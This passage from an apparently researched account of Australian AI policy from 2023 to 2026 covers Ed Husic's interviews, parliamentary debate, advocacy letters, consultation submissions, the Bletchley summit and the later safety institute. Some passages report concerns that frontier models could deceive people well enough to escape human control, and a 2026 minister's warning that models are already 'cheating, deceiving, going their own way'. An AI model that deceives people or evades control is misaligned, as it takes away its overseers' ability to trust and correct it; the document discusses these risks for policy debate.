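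Koch moved on to medicine without pressing the point, then to scams, his own example of the "dark side" of AI, and ended by saying the government looked to be "right onto it". At a press conference the same morning, Husic promised "modern laws for modern technology" and, according to Information Age, said the government would consider regulating any high-risk areas raised in the consultation. He also wanted Australia to develop a model that other countries could use.

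Later in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI briefly visited Australia and met Husic, who described the meeting in *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*. Aiken mentioned Altman's warning about extinction in her introduction, but her questions were about Altman's self-interest, disinformation and a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that had briefly moved the American stock market. Husic best summed up his approach when the picture came up, saying he had tried to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise". He then praised AI's part in developing COVID vaccines. He was describing his attitude to AI in general, not answering a question about extinction.

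Husic also told Aiken that Altman had said he would not always trust ChatGPT. Husic said nobody could count on that weakness lasting, because the technology "improves continuously". Several of the academics who dismissed the extinction statement had assumed that it would last. Husic had also asked Altman to let Australian scientists work with OpenAI to understand its models, particularly before it released new generations of ChatGPT, and said that Altman had agreed. This was the closest thing to a precaution against dangerous models that Husic described that month, and it depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

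In a podcast with the political journalist Michelle Grattan, Husic talked about the $4 trillion that AI might add to the economy, and about health, education and the skills of managers. Of the dangers, he spent the most time on deepfakes, which he feared could push governments into decisions based on events that never happened. The Conversation's written account of the podcast does not mention extinction.

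There is a good case for talking about AI as Husic did. Australia could regulate its own lenders, employers and hospitals, but most of the companies training the most powerful models were in the United States, and an Australian law would have done little to stop them. The extinction statement contained no policy for him to accept or reject. Robodebt had shown that officials can do great damage with a crude, unchecked system, and rules requiring organisations to test and explain their systems are worth having whatever one thinks of AGI. Husic had also just asked the public which risks he should worry about, and could reasonably have waited for the replies.

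Announcing the papers in *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic called the use of AI a "balancing act" between a "massive" upside and the need for safeguards. Weighing benefits against harms, and adjusting the rules as problems appear, is sensible when people can recover from the harms, but it is a weak approach to extinction risk. Robodebt was followed by court cases, repayments and a royal commission. Nobody could respond that way after an extinction, so a small chance of one deserves more attention than a small chance of another Robodebt. The word "catastrophise" also blurs the difference between expecting a catastrophe and preparing for one, and the signatories had asked only for preparation. Good Ancestors Policy's *Safe and Responsible AI* went further and raised the concern that the government might be disregarding existential and catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit".

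Australia's distance from the laboratories is a better reason for modest laws than for avoiding the subject of extinction risk. Husic wanted to offer other countries a model, and his request to Altman shows that a minister could seek some influence over the companies. His approach holds up reasonably well as a plan for domestic regulation, but he did not answer Koch's opening question. Viewers never learned whether he thought the experts were right, thought they were wrong, or felt unable to judge.

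### Parliament

The opposition responded to the papers within hours. Fletcher and Coleman (2023), in *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia*, welcomed both and called AI the most significant technology since the internet. The two Coalition frontbenchers thought public commentary dwelt on the risks and wanted more attention to the benefits. They accepted that government would probably have some part in reducing the risks, but warned it not to over-reach and stifle innovation. They asked for quick intervention only to protect intellectual property, especially that of media companies whose work AI developers were probably using without payment. The department had left intellectual property out of its paper.

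Industry also worried about over-reach. Simon Bush, who ran the Australian Information Industry Association, told Startup Daily that strict regulation made without industry's involvement would stifle innovation, and that self-regulatory frameworks could work for many existing uses in transport and health. The department had taken its two examples of high risk from those same sectors. The Coalition and the association were both asking whether the government would regulate too much, so they put little pressure on Husic to say more about extinction.

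Hill brought AI back to parliament on 19 June with a private member's motion in the Federation Chamber, the second debating room of the House of Representatives. Jenny Ware, a Liberal from New South Wales, thanked him and agreed with most of what he said, particularly that members of parliament needed to do more about AI. She also repeated two lines from the Fletcher and Coleman statement almost word for word, so it is fair to treat her speech as the party's position. She compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and said, "We should not be afraid of this technology."

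Ware listed problems for government to manage, among them misinformation, privacy, job losses, national security and the way AI interacts with people, but she did not include extinction. Like Hill in February, she wanted the government to move quickly. Hill had feared that a late start would leave people unprepared for AGI, while Ware feared that Australia would miss out on investment, jobs and growth. Their shared urgency helps to explain how a Coalition member could commend the motion of a Labor backbencher who had warned the House about human extinction four months earlier.

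In this dispute over how generously to support the industry, she also complained that the government had no minister for the digital economy and that the budget contained no new money for AI, only about $20 million a year for five years, moved from elsewhere in the industry portfolio. That is consistent with iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, which reported that the government was investing $101.2 million in responsible AI. In his own announcement, Husic had mentioned $41 million for the National AI Centre and a programme to help smaller businesses adopt AI.

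Fletcher returned to the subject in an adjournment speech on 7 August. He said it was human nature to fear the unknown, and then described AI that was already in use. Spotify recommended him songs from the 1980s. Radiologists used AI to find signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans, and an electricity company flew drones along its power lines to find sections that were about to fail. In a two-week trial at Australian ports, software examined more than 1.7 million images of shipping containers and found pests on four per cent of the containers. Fletcher argued that in many such cases AI let people do more work rather than putting them out of a job.

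These benefits are real, and they are a good argument against restricting AI in general, but they have little bearing on extinction, which Fletcher did not mention. A program that spots insect nests on a container performs a single task, and nobody had suggested that it posed an extinction risk. Even the pause proposed in the open letter would not have affected any of the systems he described. Fletcher said that the country needed to think carefully about the risks of AI, but he did not name any.

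Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio, knew the argument about extinction well. His 2021 book on existential risk, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, counted AI among the dangers. However, Husic was responsible for AI policy, and Leigh's interest in the subject had no visible effect on the consultation.

The Queensland senator James McGrath, who used the Coalition's strongest language about AI, proposed a joint select committee on the subject, with members from both houses and several parties. Labor and the Greens voted the motion down. In *Labor & Greens Reject Inquiry Into Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath accused them of sticking their heads "in a bucket of sand". He called AI a severe threat to sovereignty, national security and jobs, and said it had "the power to change everything", but did not say that it could end humanity. The department had excluded national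 security and jobs from its paper, so a committee could have examined subjects that the consultation would not cover.

McGrath gave no reasons for the other parties' votes. Labor's is the more surprising, because Hill had included a parliamentary inquiry among his suggestions in February, and Husic had said in March that inquiries were for parliament to decide. The vote may also have come later in the debate, since the only date on a copy of McGrath's release is 18 March 2024, after the government had finished its consultation and published its interim response. The Senate did set up a select committee on adopting AI in 2024, and McGrath joined it. In their *Dissenting report* to the committee's interim report, McGrath and Reynolds called for a policy that protected national security, cyber security and democratic institutions without giving up jobs and productivity.

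## The Australians for AI Safety letter and the government's later position

Seven weeks into Husic's consultation, a new group called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking him to take the subject more seriously. Mulheron (2023) reported on the radio programme The Wire on Friday 21 July 2023 that the letter had come out that day. Submissions to the consultation were due the following Wednesday.

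The letter was part of a larger campaign. Zan (2023) described the campaign on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity concerned with existential risk, was coordinating submissions with help from community organisers in effective altruism and AI safety. Greg Sadler, the charity's chief executive, was also the spokesman for Australians for AI Safety.

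According to Zan, the signatories asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI, to address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones, to work with other countries on international governance, and to support AI safety research. None of these requests would have stopped anyone from training a model, so the letter was much milder than the pause letter. Kyriacos, a community organiser who signed it, later told politicians that the group had also called for an AI Commission or similar body.

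Australians for AI Safety's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, described the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise but named only Richard Dazeley of Deakin University, who had also signed the pause letter. He said it was "simply not safe or ethical" to release increasingly advanced AI before people had the tools to analyse and monitor it. Those tools were rudimentary in 2023, so Dazeley was asking for more than the letter did. In the same release, Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but thought sensible precautions were worth taking in case it was.

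Sadler's main complaint was that Husic kept ignoring the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and had dismissed it as "darkly negative". The release does not say when or where Husic used those words, and they are not in the transcripts of his June interviews with Sunrise and The Business. The closest match there is his remark about trying not to "catastrophise". The attribution therefore depends on Sadler's account. The complaint that Husic avoided the subject is easier to support, since he had answered a question about extinction by talking about Robodebt.

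Dynamic Business' *Aussie AI safety leaders rally for greater regulation and research* followed the release closely and repeated the phrase. Good Ancestors Policy also lists two ABC radio items and a mention in Guardian Australia. Mulheron interviewed Peter Vamplew of Federation University. She began her story with cults, propaganda, misinformation and the threat to democracy, and turned to catastrophic and existential risks only later. The group seems to have published no other open letter in 2023.

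### Who wrote to the department

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions. The department's *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation* reported that over 20% came from individuals, which the department took as a sign "that citizens care about safe and responsible AI". Another 345 people attended a virtual town hall, and more than 200 went to roundtables.

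Some of those citizens had help from Good Ancestors Policy, which ran workshops on how to write a submission. About 50 people had attended by the day of the letter. Zan reported that roughly three-quarters of them were likely to make a submission, and that most would have been unlikely to do so without the workshop. If they all followed through, they produced nearly 40 of the 100 or so personal submissions. The true figure was probably lower, because people do not always do what they tell an organiser they will. There is nothing improper about this, and industry associations organise their members in the same way, but it makes the personal submissions a poor guide to how many Australians were worried about catastrophe.

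### Why a scheme built on uses misses the model

The Gradient Institute, two of whose leaders had signed the pause letter, gave the department a technical reason to rethink its three risk tiers. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), distinguished the risk of applying AI to a particular job from the risk of developing AI at all.

Application risk depends on the job an AI system does. A bank's fraud detector may block honest customers or miss thieves, but it cannot recommend a dangerous diet. Existing bank regulators are best placed to control such a system, so McCalman and colleagues wanted the government to rely mainly on existing laws and update them where necessary. Even for application risk, they objected to assigning a system a single risk level, because it might be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation,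 and a precaution against one harm may not reduce the other.

Development risk exists before anyone has chosen a job for the model. Developers were making models more capable largely by using more computing power to train them, without choosing each ability a model acquired. Testers could look for dangerous abilities but could not try every possible prompt, so an ability they missed might stay hidden until a user drew it out. Limiting users to prompts already tested would remove the danger but reduce the model to a lookup table. The abilities that worried McCalman and colleagues included helping people make chemical weapons or pandemic viruses, and deceiving people well enough to escape human control. They described the evidence for this last ability as theoretical.

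They concluded that Australia should regulate the development of frontier models as it does that of medicines and genetically modified organisms, requiring developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Because a pandemic or a major cyberattack would cross borders, they also wanted international agreements, possibly binding ones like the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

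The diagnosis is convincing, even for people who don't believe in extinction risk. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus would be dangerous whether its developer sold it to hospitals or to shops. The remedy is harder to apply. If testers can never rule out a hidden ability, no developer can prove that a model poses "no danger to public safety", and a regulator who took those words literally would approve nothing. Medicines regulators, by contrast, accept good trial results, tolerate some remaining risk and withdraw a drug if it proves harmful. McCalman and colleagues said they did not want a ban on all frontier models, so they presumably had a similar standard in mind.

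### Conditions or prohibition

The Campaign for AI Safety, the advocacy group that had worked with Roy Morgan on the August poll, did call for a ban. In its August submission to the department, it asked Australia to prohibit highly advanced AI that nobody can interpret, that acts without a human in the loop and that shows signs of dangerous capabilities. In October it repeated the case to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, asking the state to prohibit the development of increasingly powerful general-purpose AI. Its *Submission* (2023) to that inquiry described current capabilities as "optimal", with manageable risks and benefits that would take many years to exhaust.

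The group also wanted to stop the state government from using any model trained with more than about 10²³ computing operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It said most existing products fell below this limit, but the limit would have excluded GPT-4.

Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), submitted to the same inquiry a day earlier, recommended adding a "second axis" to the state's risk assessments for dangers that come from the system itself and not from a particular use. This is close to the Gradient Institute's development risk. The charity also wanted a national safety laboratory and more university research, and it wanted developers to remain liable for unpredictable behaviour. It also recommended that the federal government use its existing import permits to make foreign laboratories screen orders for synthetic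 DNA, which would have been useful even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

In principle the two groups were far apart, since one wanted AI to stop roughly where it was and the other would let it continue under conditions. But Good Ancestors Policy also asked New South Wales to keep out new frontier models unless their developers had done enough research into the models' inner workings (interpretability research) to show that unpredictable behaviour was "highly unlikely". No laboratory could have shown that in 2023, so the condition would initially have had almost the same effect as a ban on new models in the state.

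A rule about which models people could deploy in New South Wales might also have had more practical effect than a ban on developing frontier models there. There was very little frontier development in the state to ban, but a deployment rule would at least have affected the American companies' sales.

### Husic at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A few days earlier, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) explained in *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* that the organisers had limited it to misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them. Hill had described much the same two dangers to parliament in February. The organisers explicitly excluded bias, misinformation, discrimination and job losses, which were most of what Australian politicians had been discussing all year.

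Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted Australia to take a leading role. The country had scientific expertise but no large AI company to protect, and its diplomats had helped broker agreements on international law in cyberspace in 2013 and 2021.

Husic attended with the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, and signed the Bletchley Declaration for Australia, alongside the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. This went further than anything Husic had said in June, though they did not warn of extinction. Husic also announced in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* that Australia would share expertise with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate leading companies' models during development.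 Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, would join the panel overseeing an annual report on the science of frontier AI.

Sabra Lane of the ABC radio programme AM put the passage about catastrophic harm to Husic and asked whether the lack of policy goals was a problem. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Husic called the summit a "seismic shift" and said it confirmed that the days of self-regulation were over. When Lane said that Sam Altman had warned of a threat to humanity and asked why Australia was taking so long, Husic talked about safety institutes and the consultation. He returned to the threat himself when Lane asked when laws would pass, saying "I don't think really that the worry is that the robots will take over". He thought AI-generated misinformation might take over instead.

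Husic may only have meant that misinformation was more urgent, and Australian lawmakers could do more about it. But the word "robots" made loss of control sound sillier than it was, because capable software that people cannot contain would be dangerous even without robots. He had also just committed Australia to working with other governments to test the next generation of models for serious dangers, which would be odd if misinformation were the main concern.

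Husic used nearly the same line in January, when a journalist at his *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* asked whether his views had changed since the consultation began. He said his biggest concern about generative AI was disinformation taking over, not robots, and that the summit had reinforced it. Misinformation was supposed to be outside the summit's scope, but people there had shown him how fabricated material could spread on social media until a government responded to something that had never happened. He had described the same fear on Michelle Grattan's podcast the previous June.

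### The interim response against the four requests

On 17 January 2024 the government published its interim response to the submissions. It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails, its term for binding safety duties on those who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. In the meantime it planned a voluntary safety standard, work with industry on labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary group of expert advisers.

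The Australian Government partly met the request to recognise catastrophic and existential risks. It undertook to support global action on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI", words that Husic had not used in his 2023 interviews. Its response mentions catastrophic harm only when summarising submissions, and does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The phrase "risks to humanity" could cover extinction, but it could also cover harm to democracy.

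On addressing uncertain catastrophic risks alongside known ones, the government accepted that existing regulation did not deal adequately with frontier models. It recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" for developing, deploying and using them. It also recorded the objection that a risk-based approach would miss unpredictable risks from general-purpose models, which was the Gradient Institute's central point. This was a real change from the discussion paper, in which the department had only asked how its tiers might apply to such models. But the government committed only to considering obligations, and most of the plan still concerned AI in particular settings. When journalists asked Husic for examples of high risk, he gave driverless cars and software that hires or fires people.

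The signatories got most of what they wanted on international governance. The government promised to carry out its Bletchley commitments, support the scientific report and work with other countries to test new models. It said the frontier AI it was interested in was "not being developed in Australia", so cooperation was the only way to influence it.

The signatories got almost nothing on safety research. The government listed $75.7 million for AI in the 2023–24 budget, which covered support for small businesses adopting AI, the National AI Centre and programmes to train graduates. None of this money was specifically for research into making advanced AI safe, and all of it predated the government's response. Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes, but Australia did not announce one.

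It is hard to credit the letter with much of the change in the government's position. The government did not mention it, and the line about risks to humanity directly follows a promise to be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, the probable source of the idea. Australia would very likely have signed the declaration without the letter, since its closest allies and its largest trading partner all signed. In July, someone replying to Zan's post thought it "essentially certain" that Australia would be a sceptical voice in any international negotiations. Less than four months later, Australia signed the declaration along with the other countries. The letter might have helped to change the government's mind, but a simpler explanation is that the forecast was too pessimistic.

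The submissions are more likely than the letter to have influenced the duties for frontier models. The department said that submissions had asked for guardrails against unforeseen risks from these models, and the objection to the tiers also came from submissions. Good Ancestors Policy and the workshop participants, who were behind the letter, also wrote to the department, so they probably had more effect through the consultation than through the letter. Nobody can cleanly separate the consultation's effect from that of the Bletchley summit, because officials wrote their response after both.

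### From guardrails to a safety institute

In May 2024 the government joined other countries in Seoul in committing to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, though Australians for AI Safety complained in August that Husic had not said how Australia would meet this commitment. On 5 September he released a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Good Ancestors Policy's *Mandatory Guardrails* called it substantially more mature than the 2023 discussion paper, because the department now acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including as a weapon, and proposed duties for developers as well as for businesses using their systems. The proposal answered much of the Gradient Institute's objection but never became law.

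Before the May 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety published another open letter, asking for a safety institute and an AI Act. The group's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* also announced a scorecard comparing the parties' positions. Labor won, but Tim Ayres replaced Husic as minister. According to the group's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), Ayres received a further letter from hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens on his first day, 14 May. The group told him that Husic had been slow to act on the Seoul commitment. In June, The Guardian's *Australia Has 'No Alternative' but to Embrace AI* (2025) reported Ayres' view that Australia should move quickly and seek to lead the world in AI.

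Labor then set up the AI Safety Institute the group wanted, under its National AI Plan, but did not pass the Act. It dropped its plan for dedicated AI laws and relied on existing ones. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* reported that Toby Walsh criticised this decision at the National Press Club. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported in July that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, had called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Two months earlier, Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026) had previewed a lecture in which Andrew Leigh, by then assistant minister for productivity, named rogue AI and engineered pandemics as the most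 likely causes of human extinction over the next century. Husic, now a backbencher, was urging his party to place stricter rules on AI companies, and said in The Guardian's *Ed Husic tells Labor to get tougher on AI companies* that letting them regulate themselves was "doomed to fail".
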